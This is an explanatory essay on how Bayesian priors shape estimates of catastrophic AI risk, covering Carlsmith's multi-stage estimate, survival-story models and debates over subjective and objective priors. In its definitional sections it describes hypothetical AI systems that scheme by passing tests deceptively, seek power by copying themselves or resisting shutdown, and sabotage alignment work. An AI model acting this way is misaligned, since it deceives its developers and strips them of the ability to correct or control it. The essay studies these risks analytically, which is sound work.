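# Subjective and objective priors in Bayesian estimates of catastrophic AI risk

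## What a prior is and why it matters here

A prior is the probability that a person gives a hypothesis before considering a particular body of evidence. In Bayesian reasoning, the person then revises the prior in light of that evidence, and the revised probability is called the posterior. Many people who estimate the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) reason this way, sometimes with explicit numbers but often without them. Their estimates start from a prior on some hypothesis, such as that an AI system will try to gain power over people, or that it is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

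Philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about where a prior should come from. Subjective Bayesians hold that a rational person may start from any, or nearly any, prior that obeys the axioms of probability. Objective Bayesians hold that a given state of evidence or ignorance determines one rational prior, or nearly one. When data are plentiful, the disagreement often makes little practical difference, because people who start from different priors end up with similar estimates. An AI catastrophe is a harder case because none has happened. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that experts who put a probability on one often have to use their best guesses because they lack empirical evidence.

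### Which kind of probability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three concepts of probability. The first is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim, regardless of what anyone thinks. The second is a particular person's degree of confidence. The third is a physical feature of the world, such as the tendency of a radium atom to decay within a given period.

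Long-run frequency is the most familiar account of physical probability. In its simplest version, the probability of an attribute is the share of cases in some actual class that have it. This works badly for events that happen once. A coin tossed only once would have a probability of heads of exactly 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Richard von Mises, who tied probability to infinite sequences instead, accepted that "probability of death" then has no meaning for a single person. Frequencies also depend on the class in which one counts. A person can be male, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and the share of people who live to 80 probably differs between those groups. Propensity theories treat probability as a disposition of a physical set-up, and some of them apply to single occasions, but they give little help in measuring the disposition of a set-up that has never run.

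Humanity will develop advanced AI for the first time only once. One could class that event with new technologies, arms races, or encounters between more and less capable species, and each class gives a different frequency. Forecasters' track records do not solve this problem. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that a forecaster's good record on elections is no guide to the quality of their estimate for an unprecedented event. A LessWrong forum post, *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, similarly contrasts the probability that a bridge collapses with a P(doom), the informal name for a person's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. The post does not reject Bayesian methods, and it treats quantifying uncertainty as generally a good idea.

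The numbers in this debate are mostly credences, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians hold that credences must be coherent, which means at least that none is negative and that the credences in a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities sum to 1. They also hold that when evidence comes in, a person must reduce their credence in the possibilities it rules out to zero and scale up their other credences by a common factor, which preserves the ratios among them.

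### Bayes' rule in odds form

The second requirement has a convenient expression in terms of odds, which are a probability divided by its complement (a credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4). For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

or in words: posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. To derive the formula, one writes Bayes' theorem for H, writes it again for not-H, and divides. The overall probability of the evidence appears in both lines and cancels.

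Suppose developers find evidence that is ten times more likely if their AI is scheming (behaving well in training or testing to gain power later) than if it is not. An engineer who started with a 1% probability of scheming had odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by ten gives odds of 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. A colleague who started at 50% had odds of 1 to 1 and moves to 10 to 1, which is a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. They agree on how strong the evidence is, yet one still thinks scheming is unlikely and the other is nearly sure of it. Their odds differ by a factor of 99, just as they did before the evidence, because both were multiplied by ten.

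Evidence can also be much weaker than this. In an invented example, an honest model passes a safety test 99% of the time, and a schemer, which knows what the testers want to see, passes 95% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds of scheming by 0.96. Someone who put the probability of scheming at 25% before the test would put it at about 24% after a pass, so the posterior depends almost entirely on the prior.

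Likelihood ratios can be uncertain too, though in textbook examples they usually are not. If a coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, each hypothesis fixes the probability of heads, so two people can disagree only about the prior. The hypothesis that a model is scheming does not fix the probability of any given test result, so someone has to estimate it. Disputes about AI risk therefore involve at least two uncertain numbers, the prior and the likelihood ratio, but only the prior is by definition set without using the evidence under discussion.

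### Power-seeking misalignment and scheming

Two hypotheses about AI systems recur in these estimates. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith carefully defined each while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that an AI's designers did not intend and that arises from problems with its objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price is not misaligned, because the mistake did not come from its objectives. An electricity-grid controller whose faulty objectives lead it to cut off one of two towns during certain storms is misaligned, and perhaps very harmful, but it is not seeking power. In power-seeking misalignment, faulty objectives lead the AI to pursue power over humans in ways its developers did not intend. It might hack into extra computing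 resources, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown. The reason to expect this from capable planners is that power helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. A sufficiently capable power-seeking system would work against the people attempting to contain it, and enough such failures could leave humanity permanently without control over its future.

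Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines a schemer as an AI that aims for high reward during training as part of a strategy for getting power later, for itself or for other AIs. He distinguishes schemers from AIs that only pretend to be more aligned than they are, and from AIs that understand their training process and seek high reward for its own sake. A schemer must understand its own situation, have goals that reach beyond the stretch of activity that training rewards, and believe that performing well now will serve those goals. Other writers call scheming deceptive alignment.

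A scheming AI is dangerous partly because it passes tests. Developers may then deploy it, give it more responsibility and use it in safety research. Carlsmith worries especially about "early undermining", in which such systems sabotage human efforts to align and secure their successors. Concealment also makes it hard to base the probability of scheming on an observed frequency. Even if a developer trained the same kind of model a thousand times, the developer could not simply count the schemers, because each would be hiding its scheming.

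On these definitions a schemer seeks power, but an AI can seek power without having gamed its training. If every schemer counts as a case of power-seeking misalignment, coherence imposes the small constraint that no one can assign scheming a higher probability than power-seeking misalignment in the same system.

### From one system to a catastrophe

The probability that a given system has either property is different from the probability of a catastrophe, and arguments about priors go wrong when they confuse the two. In his report on power-seeking, Carlsmith connects them through six claims about the period to 2070, each conditional on the ones before: (1) it becomes feasible to build capable, planning, strategically aware AI; (2) there are strong incentives to do so; (3) systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than superficially attractive systems that don't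 avoid it; (4) some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage (he suggests more than a trillion dollars' worth); (5) the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) this loss is an existential catastrophe. Multiplying his credences in the six claims gave roughly 5%, a figure he later raised to above 10%.

A prior on "this AI will seek power" does not by itself determine the probability of catastrophe. That probability is a product of several steps, and it can be low even if one step is likely. Misaligned systems might be common but too weak to do much, or people might notice and correct them. Conversely, if each of a hundred deployed systems had an independent 1% chance of serious power-seeking, the chance that at least one of them would do it is about 63%. Independence is a poor assumption for systems with similar training, though, and if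 either all or none of them sought power, the chance would be only 1%.

It also matters whether the property is a disposition or an event. Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned with respect to power-seeking if it would not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input, and practically aligned if it does not do so on the inputs it will actually receive. A system may fail the stricter standard and still never engage in misaligned power-seeking.

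The meaning of "catastrophe" also varies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for harms that reach about a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, and "existential" for those from which humanity could never regain its full potential. It also lists routes to disaster that don't require misaligned AI, including deliberate misuse and the gradual loss of human control as AI spreads through social institutions. A P(doom) that counts all of these should be higher than one that covers only power-seeking.

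### Prior to which evidence, and whose

A probability is a prior relative to evidence not yet considered and a posterior relative to evidence already considered. In 2023 Carlsmith gave a subjective probability of about 25% that a goal-directed, situationally aware, somewhat better than human-level model would scheme if developers trained it with the standard methods of the time on varied, long-horizon tasks. A researcher who then runs an experiment on scheming could use 25% as the prior. For Carlsmith it was already a posterior, because he had weighed what he knew about machine learning and many arguments on both sides. He had built no quantitative model of those considerations, and said he was pulling the number from his gut. The 25% also depends on what he would have believed before considering them, which he did not state separately and perhaps could not have.

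Most published AI-risk figures combine a prior with evidence in a single number. A forecaster's estimate of 10% could come from a prior of about 1% and evidence that favoured catastrophe by ten to one, or from a prior of 10% and neutral evidence. Two forecasters can publish the same figure while disagreeing about both the prior and the evidence, and their estimates may diverge as soon as new evidence appears.

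A current credence should also account for evidence that might arrive later. In an essay on how people change their minds about AI risk, Carlsmith noticed that many became much more worried each time an impressive model appeared. That makes sense if the progress surprised them. But a good Bayesian should not be able to predict such a rise in advance, because today's credence has to equal the average of one's possible later credences, weighted by their probability. Someone at 1% who thinks there is a 50% chance that next year's models will move them to 10% should already be at 5% or more.

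The word "prior" can also be ambiguous about whose uncertainty it represents. In the theory of Bayesian agents, it often means a probability distribution that designers build into an AI. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues that judging whether an AI's conduct will be catastrophic requires the beliefs of the designer or some third party, since a prior inside the agent is one of the things being evaluated. The priors in dispute in AI-risk estimates are likewise human beliefs.

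### The dilemma

The difficulty about priors can now take the form of an argument.

1. An estimate of catastrophic AI risk is fit to guide decisions only if its author can justify the prior it rests on.
2. Coherence alone does not justify a prior.
3. The rules on offer for an objective prior do not single one out.
4. Nothing else justifies a prior.
5. Therefore no estimate of catastrophic AI risk is fit to guide decisions.

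The example of the engineers supports Premise 2, since 1% and 50% are equally coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker case. After seeing a hundred ravens, all black, one person becomes more confident that the next will be black and another becomes less confident, though both started with coherent priors. Premise 3 is more contentious. The best-known rule is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Critics object that the resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. The argument also needs Premise 4, which usually goes unstated. Some Bayesians would reject it because they think intellectual virtues other than coherence and freedom from bias can constrain a prior.

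There are four main responses. Subjective Bayesians accept personal priors, and deny either that a usable estimate needs more justification than coherence provides or that the lack of a unique prior is a defect. Objective Bayesians try to repair the rules so that premise 3 is false. Others decline to rely on a single probability, at least for some purposes. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts forecasting as an academic activity and objects only to its use in public policy. CSET recommends that policymakers supplement the single probability with other tools for handling uncertainty. The fourth response keeps Bayes' rule but drops the assumption that a person must have one prior. If a person instead holds a set of priors, say everything from 1% to 50%, the tenfold evidence of scheming yields posteriors from about 9% to about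 91%.

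## Priors as personal degrees of belief

Subjective Bayesians answer the dilemma by holding that a prior needs little or no justification beyond coherence. Most of the case for this view comes from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, the Italian mathematician and actuary Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, and the American statistician Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* was published in 1954.

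Ramsey was replying to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who thought that people can perceive objective relations of probability between propositions. Ramsey said he could not perceive any and suspected that nobody else could, since people agreed so little about what these relations were. He could, however, identify the part a belief plays in action. Someone who walks to the station is in effect betting that a train will run, and the worse the odds they would accept on that bet, the stronger their belief. De Finetti went further and denied that probabilities exist anywhere except in people's minds. Deductive logic offers a parallel, because it can show that someone's beliefs are inconsistent without determining what they should believe.

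This argument is somewhat persuasive for AI risk, because people who build, fund or regulate advanced AI act on some degree of confidence that it won't end in catastrophe, whether or not they state a number. Carlsmith similarly writes that our actions often express "bets" about the future even when we make no explicit forecast.

### The Dutch book argument

Coherence still rules out some combinations of credences. People with incoherent credences are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. For example, if every scheming model counts as a case of power-seeking misalignment, an investor would be incoherent if she had a 25% credence that a certain model is scheming but only a 15% credence that it has power-seeking misalignment.

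Suppose that Ana treats her credences as fair prices. She will pay $25 for a ticket that pays her $100 if the model is scheming. For $15 she will also sell a ticket that obliges her to pay $100 if the model is a power-seeker. She is now $10 down, and no outcome gets it back for her:

| What is true of the model | Scheming ticket | Power-seeking ticket | Ana's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It schemes, and so seeks power | +$75 | −$85 | −$10 |
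| It seeks power without scheming | −$25 | −$85 | −$110 |
| Neither | −$25 | +$15 | −$10 |

De Finetti proved that anyone whose credences break the probability axioms is open to a book like this. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that no such book can be made against someone whose credences obey the axioms. In 1973 Paul Teller published a related argument, which he credited to David Lewis, that someone who plans to revise their credences in a way that conflicts with Bayes' rule is open to a sure loss from bets spread over time.

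The theorems are valid, but they assume that credences set betting prices, which is a poor assumption for AI catastrophe. A ticket that pays $100 if humanity permanently loses power is worth almost nothing to its holder, even one who is certain it will pay. Many defenders therefore treat the bets as a sign of inconsistency. Ana values the same prospects in two incompatible ways, which would be a fault even if she never placed a bet. The argument also doesn't determine which coherent prior to hold, since neither the engineer who started at 1% nor the colleague who started at 50% is exposed to a sure loss.

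### Arguments from preference and from accuracy

Savage started from preferences instead of prices. He treated an option as a list of the outcomes it would produce in each possible state of the world, and set out conditions on how a rational person ranks options. The ranking must be complete and transitive, and it must satisfy the "sure-thing principle": if two options have the same result in some states, those states should not affect the choice between them. For example, a preference between two safety tests should not depend on what happens if the laboratory closes before either can run. Savage then proved a representation theorem: if a person's preferences meet all his conditions, exactly one probability function, together with a scale of utilities, represents that person as always preferring the option with the higher expected utility.

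One way to measure someone's credence that a model is scheming is to offer them a choice between a prize if it is scheming and the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. The questioner varies the number of red balls until the person has no preference between the two. If that happens at 25 red balls, their credence in scheming is 25%. Because the prize is the same, the result doesn't depend on how much they value money.

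However, Savage's theorem picks out a single probability function only if a prize is worth the same in every state, an assumption that fails most clearly in a catastrophe. Some critics add that behaving as if one had certain credences is different from having them. Two people can also satisfy Savage's conditions with very different probabilities, so this argument too leaves the choice of prior open.

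In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce offered an argument for coherence that doesn't rely on bets or preferences. It scores a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and measures a person's inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between their credences and those values. Ana's credences are 25% that the model is scheming and 15% that it seeks power. If the model is scheming, and therefore seeks power, her inaccuracy is 0.75² + 0.85², or 1.285. Putting both credences at 20% would lower it to 1.28. The same change would lower her inaccuracy from 0.785 to 0.68 if the model seeks power without scheming, and from 0.085 to 0.08 if it does neither. She can work out, without any evidence about the model, that the coherent pair is closer to the truth in every case. Building on a theorem of de Finetti's, Joyce showed that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate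 in every case. Coherent credences have no such alternative when squared distance is the measure.

Unsquared distance does not give the same result. With squared distance, each coherent person also expects their own credence to be the most accurate. The engineer, whose credence is 1%, expects an inaccuracy of about 0.01 from it and 0.25 from the colleague's 50%. The colleague expects 0.25 from 50% and 0.49 from the engineer's 1%. Accuracy alone therefore gives neither of them a reason to change their credence.

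### Carlsmith's six conditional credences

Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk is a careful attempt to use the subjective method. He assigned a credence to each of six claims about the period to 2070, conditional on the earlier claims being true, and briefly explained where each figure came from.

| Claim, given those before it | Credence | Running product | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, planning, strategically aware AI becomes feasible | 65% | 65% | His own forecast of AI progress, informed by expert opinion |
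| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | Planning helps with many tasks, but collections of specialised systems might do instead |
| Avoiding unintended power-seeking is much harder than building attractive systems that don't avoid it | 40% | 20.8% | Objectives are hard to control, but training and testing may remove much of the problem |
| Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Some developers will be careless, though earlier accidents may prompt a response |
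| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | A trillion dollars is only about six Hurricane Katrinas |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | A judgement he had "not thought about very much" |

Carlsmith's numbers are posteriors relative to what he knew in 2021, and they can serve as priors for anything learned since. He asked readers to treat them as very tentative. When he substituted low-end and high-end figures, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

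In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. The note has no new figures for the six claims, so readers can't tell which probabilities he changed. If he had gone from 5% to 10% by Bayes' rule alone, his odds would have risen from 1:19 to 1:9. That takes only weak evidence, about twice as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

A standing objection to this method is that multiplying probabilities across many stages biases the result downwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". One reason is that people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier claims have come true. In a world where alignment has proved hard and AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, the later steps may look much more likely than they do now. If the third, fourth and fifth credences were 60%, 80% and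 60%, the total would be about 14%. People may also be reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so each extra stage lowers the total. Someone who never gives a stage more than 90% can reach a total of at most 53% with six stages, or 35% with ten.

The conclusion can also be true when some of the claims are false. A laboratory without strong incentives to build a dangerous system might still build one out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith accepted that the product of his probabilities was a lower bound for this reason, and said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that 5% was far too low. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to asking what humanity must do to avoid a catastrophe, rather than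 what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The reviewer thinks the first framing may systematically lower people's estimates, and likens this worry to Soares's view that it may be more natural to split the risk into alternative routes than into steps that must all occur.

Carlsmith replies that using fewer stages can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he recast the argument with three claims: feasibility at 65%, the difficulty of avoiding power-seeking at 35%, and a resulting existential catastrophe at 20%. He also wrote versions in which the claims describe things going well. All the versions put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 5%. This agreement supports his estimate less than it appears to, because he had deliberately tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions and said he had got used to thinking in terms of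 the original six claims.

The check reveals a small incoherence. Multiplying the probabilities gives 5.1% for the six-claim version and 4.6% for the three-claim version, but the three-claim version can't be less probable, because any future in which all six claims are true is also one in which all three are true. Ana made the same mistake, and here it amounts to about 60 cents per $100 ticket. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on the difference, since both figures round to 5% and he regards differences of this size as noise. But it shows that coherence is harder to achieve in practice than in a textbook, even for someone checking for it.

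### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the exercise round. Three philosophers, they begin with a short argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways in which the argument could fail:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
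- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They compare these to four coins tossed in turn. If any coin lands heads, humanity survives and the tossing stops. Destruction requires four tails. If *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the chances of each story, each on the assumption that the ones before it have failed, then

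$$P(\text{doom})=(1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)(1-s_4)$$

With a chance of 0.5 for every story, P(doom) is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. With 0.9 for every story, it is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. The paper works through several imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
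| "Alignment fan" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each story's chance of failing, and so by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They argue that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of at most 80% must give extremely powerful AI a chance of at least 20%. To keep P(doom) under 5%, that person must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would then prevent destruction.

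These figures are estimates of a different quantity from Carlsmith's. They cover a few thousand years, while his stop at 2070. Destruction here includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, but not the loss of political control alone if people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc disputes that these stories show a significant risk. Cappelen and colleagues treat the strong optimist's figures as unreasonable. Svarc argues that to justify this they would have to show that a credence of 0.9 or more in the alignment story is unreasonable, and that they do not. They expect AI systems to have goals that conflict with those of some humans, but Svarc points out that nation-states do too, and that this alone hardly shows that nation-states will destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues also rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power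 is useful for a wide range of goals. Svarc accepts this idea but thinks it is too weak to support their conclusion. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. The argument would need the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best option is to pursue power even if that means destroying humanity.

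Svarc also questions the paper's evidence that current training methods fail. Some of it comes from researchers who deliberately built their examples to show the failure, and who warned that these examples were a poor guide to how often it would happen in practice.

If the moderate optimist raises their credence in alignment from 0.5 to 0.9 and changes nothing else, P(doom) falls from 6.25% to 1.25%. For the alignment fan, the same change lowers it from 21.6% to 4.3%. So if 0.9 is a reasonable credence in alignment, a reasonable person need not accept "at least 5%". Svarc doesn't argue that 0.9 is correct, though, and his reply is compatible with a much higher risk.

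### How the choice of structure moves the number

Neither way of dividing up the problem is logically biased. Cappelen and colleagues observe that negating any premise of another philosopher's argument for AI catastrophe produces a survival story. The same is true of Carlsmith's claims; for example, humanity could survive because there are no strong incentives to build capable planning systems. A perfectly coherent person would get the same probability either way.

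People often have no settled credence about a hard question, and many will say something near 50%. If someone answers 50% at every step, the probability of catastrophe depends only on how many steps the argument has. Carlsmith's six claims give 1.6%, and four survival stories give 6.25%. Merging the two plateau stories into one gives 12.5%. Cappelen and colleagues also allow for a fifth story, covering ways of surviving that nobody has thought of, and adding it to the original four gives 3.1%.

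Answering in this way is incoherent, because someone who gives the combined plateaus a 50% chance can't also give each one 50%. The two failure probabilities must multiply to 0.5, so each is about 71% if they are equal. Coherence doesn't determine which correction to make, since the person could either raise the failure probabilities of the separate plateaus or lower that of the combined one.

The burden of proof has a similar effect. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh notes that people debating AI usually start by assuming that humanity will survive, and then ask how likely a catastrophe is. The survival-stories model starts by assuming destruction and considers what might prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues regard this as an advantage because sceptics must say how they expect humanity to survive, instead of only criticising arguments for risk. But Bayes' rule has no burden of proof, so a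 reader who finds the arguments on both sides inconclusive should keep roughly their prior. If they instead treat whatever is unproven as unlikely, the framing determines their prior, and they will reach a high P(doom) by doubting each survival story or a low one by doubting each claim about danger.

Vredenburgh also doubts that one successful story is enough for survival. Some risks build up gradually, as when banks become more fragile over years until a shock brings them down. AI that never gets past a technical plateau could still weaken institutions in this way. If, for illustration, a 2% chance of destruction remains even when one of the four stories comes true, the moderate optimist's P(doom) rises from 6.25% to about 8.1%. Omitting this remaining risk makes the four-story product too low, although omitting other ways to survive has the opposite effect.

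### The coherent crank

A man could be 99.99% sure, for no reason he can give, that the next AI model any company releases will exterminate humanity. His other credences could be perfectly consistent with this one, so that nobody can make a Dutch book against him. If rationality requires only coherence, he is as rational as Carlsmith. This is the main objection to subjective Bayesianism. De Finetti's followers can accept the conclusion and reply that he can't be refuted by logic alone, though everyone else may still think he is badly wrong. Many Bayesians find that reply inadequate.

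Part of the answer is practical, since people reveal more of their view by giving many connected probabilities than by giving one. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a questionnaire for reviewers of Carlsmith's report, asked for rough subjective probabilities on the report's claims because even rough numbers were preferable to words such as "plausible" or "significant risk". Breaking a view into parts also shows what it commits someone to. In the four-story model, for example, the strong optimist who reaches a P(doom) of 0.01% must be 90% confident that, if science doesn't stop AI, a worldwide ban will hold for thousands of years.

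Careful estimators can also criticise their own numbers using considerations their model leaves out. Carlsmith noted that his argument described a very specific way for the future to go, and that visions of this general type tend to be wrong. He also noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to allow for both, though only hazily. None of this would stop someone determined to keep an unreasonable view, who could still answer a whole questionnaire coherently. It mostly helps people who would change their minds if they saw what their views implied.

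In 1980, David Lewis proposed adding a rule to coherence, which he called the Principal Principle. Under this rule, someone who knows the physical chance of an event, and has no better information about how it will turn out, should have a credence equal to that chance. Someone who knows only that a coin is fair, for example, should not be 90% sure of heads. De Finetti showed how to learn from frequencies without assuming that physical chances exist. If someone thinks that the order of a series of outcomes doesn't affect its probability, and that the series could go on indefinitely, they must bet as though it had a fixed but unknown bias. They will then generally learn about that bias from the observed frequency. With enough shared data, many people who start with very different priors will reach similar estimates.

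Requiring degrees of belief to fit known frequencies constrains parts of an AI-risk estimate, such as how often a given kind of model fails a given test, but it constrains the overall estimate much less. Nobody knows the frequency of AI catastrophes among civilisations that build advanced AI, and forecasters' track records on other questions are at best indirect evidence. Someone could therefore accept every known frequency and still assign eccentric probabilities to the remaining steps.

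That leaves the question of whether evidence alone can make a credence unreasonable. According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence supports exactly one credence in any claim, while permissivists hold that it can support several. Roger White defended uniqueness in 2005 by arguing that permissivism would make credences arbitrary. Suppose I believe my evidence permits credences of both 1% and 50%, and mine is 1%. I could have reached 50% just as rationally, so it is hard to see why I should trust my figure more than if a pill had picked it at random. Permissivists such as Miriam Schoenfield reply that people bring different standards to the evidence, for example in how they weigh simplicity against fit, and that it can be rational to rely on one's own standards, by which the credence is not arbitrary.

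Neither side has won this argument, but we can call the crank irrational without settling it. We need only claim that some coherent priors are unreasonable, which doesn't imply that only one is reasonable. For example, Svarc disagrees with Cappelen and colleagues about whether 0.9 is within the permitted range, and neither offers a uniquely correct number. A strict subjective Bayesian couldn't take part in that dispute, because the strong optimist's credences are coherent and strict subjectivists require nothing more. Even if there were only one correct prior on AI catastrophe, that would be of limited use to forecasters, who might have no way to find it.

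Permissivism allows different people to rationally hold different priors, but it doesn't justify drift in one person's estimate. Moving from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11, so if Carlsmith's central estimate moves that far because his mood has changed, he is treating his mood as evidence with a Bayes factor of 11. He clearly doesn't endorse this, and he gives the instability as a reason not to put much weight on his numbers.

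### Whose prior counts

If priors are personal degrees of belief, an estimate of catastrophic risk has to be based on someone's beliefs. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses the prior of the AI's designer or a third party, since an agent judged by its own prior could look safe only because its beliefs are bad.

The designer in this account has two kinds of uncertainty. One is empirical, since the designer may not know how the world will respond to the agent's actions. The other is "specification uncertainty", which comes from not having had the time to write down exactly what one knows or wants. The paper assumes that designers could specify their own preferences with enough time, so it treats all uncertainty about preferences as specification uncertainty.

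The definition depends on the prior because it compares two expected values calculated from it. The first, called the baseline, is the expected value of leaving the agent switched off, and the second is that of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. An agent's performance is catastrophic to the degree that it falls from the first towards the second. In a toy example on a 48-by-48 grid, the baseline is about 7.8 and the second value is 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 or less has undone at least half of the benefit. The baseline is positive because the prior assumes that past human activity has left the world in a fairly good state and that people will go on improving it. If the prior assumed that people had made things worse, the baseline could be negative, and the definition would no longer make sense. A third party with a gloomier view of the present could therefore disagree with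 the designer about whether the same agent was catastrophic.

For a technology that could affect everyone, it isn't obvious that the developer's prior should prevail. A developer who puts the probability of scheming at 1% and a regulator who puts it at 50% may both be coherent, and the arguments of Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage concern one person's credences, not how to combine two people's. Averaging is the natural compromise, but the result depends on whether they average before or after updating on evidence. The average of their priors is 25.5%, which evidence favouring scheming by ten to one raises to about 77%. If they each update on that evidence first and then average, they get about 50%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds gives about 50% in either order. However, it also gives a combined prior of about 9% instead of 25.5%, so the choice of pooling method largely determines the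 prior.

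## Priors fixed by rules for ignorance

A developer may put the probability of scheming at 1% and a regulator at 50% after reading the same papers and seeing the same test results. Objective Bayesians think at least one of them has made a mistake. If nothing in the evidence explains the gap, it must come from temperament, habit or commercial interest, none of which bears on whether the model is scheming. The physicist Edwin Jaynes, probably the best-known defender of this view, treated this as a matter of consistency. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he required anyone with the same state of knowledge in two problems to assign the same probabilities in both.

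Setting priors by rule also has a practical advantage in public decisions. A regulator can't accept a company's prior just because it is coherent, since a company that wants to release a model could coherently start with a 1% or a 0.001% probability of catastrophe. If the prior comes from a published rule, outsiders can recompute it and argue about the inputs instead of the company's sincerity.

Objective Bayesians can also argue that coherence alone doesn't oblige anyone to learn from experience. Michael Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* describes a process about which we know only that each run has one of two outcomes. Suppose it is a safety test that a model passes or fails. A sceptic who gives every possible sequence of results the same probability will still put the probability of another pass at 1/2 after 98 passes in a row. Someone who instead treats every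 possible chance of passing as equally likely will follow Laplace's rule of succession. After *i* straight passes, that rule puts the probability of another at (*i*+1)/(*i*+2), which is 99% after 98 passes. Both people are coherent, so although most of us would call the sceptic unreasonable, we need some constraint on priors beyond coherence to do so.

### Known chances and even credences

The philosopher Jon Williamson states the objective view as three norms. Under the probability norm, degrees of belief must obey the axioms of probability. Under calibration, they must fit the evidence, including any known physical chances. Under equivocation, they must be spread roughly as evenly as the evidence allows across the basic outcomes that a person's language can express. Many subjective Bayesians accept some form of calibration but reject equivocation.

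The usual way to make calibration exact is David Lewis's Principal Principle, the rule that credence should match known chance:

$$P(A\mid \text{the chance of }A\text{ is }x,\ E)=x$$

Here E is any admissible evidence, which roughly means evidence that bears on A only by bearing on A's chance. Suppose developers know that their chatbot has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer to a certain prompt. Once they have read the answer, they no longer have to assign a probability of 2% to its being harmful, because the answer is inadmissible evidence.

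People often know only the range in which a chance lies. If audits showed that models trained in a certain way have a 5% to 20% chance of being schemers, calibration would limit credences to that range. Equivocation between "schemer" and "not a schemer" would then select 20%, the value nearest to 1/2. A rule that sounds neutral can therefore produce the highest estimate the evidence permits.

James Hawthorne, Jürgen Landes, Christian Wallmann and Williamson have argued that the Principal Principle itself implies indifference. Suppose an auditor knows that a coin has a 70% chance of heads and knows nothing about whether a model is scheming. She then learns that either the coin landed heads and the model is scheming, or the coin landed tails and the model isn't. On their account this news is admissible, so her credence in heads should stay at 70%. That is possible only if her credence in scheming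 was 1/2.

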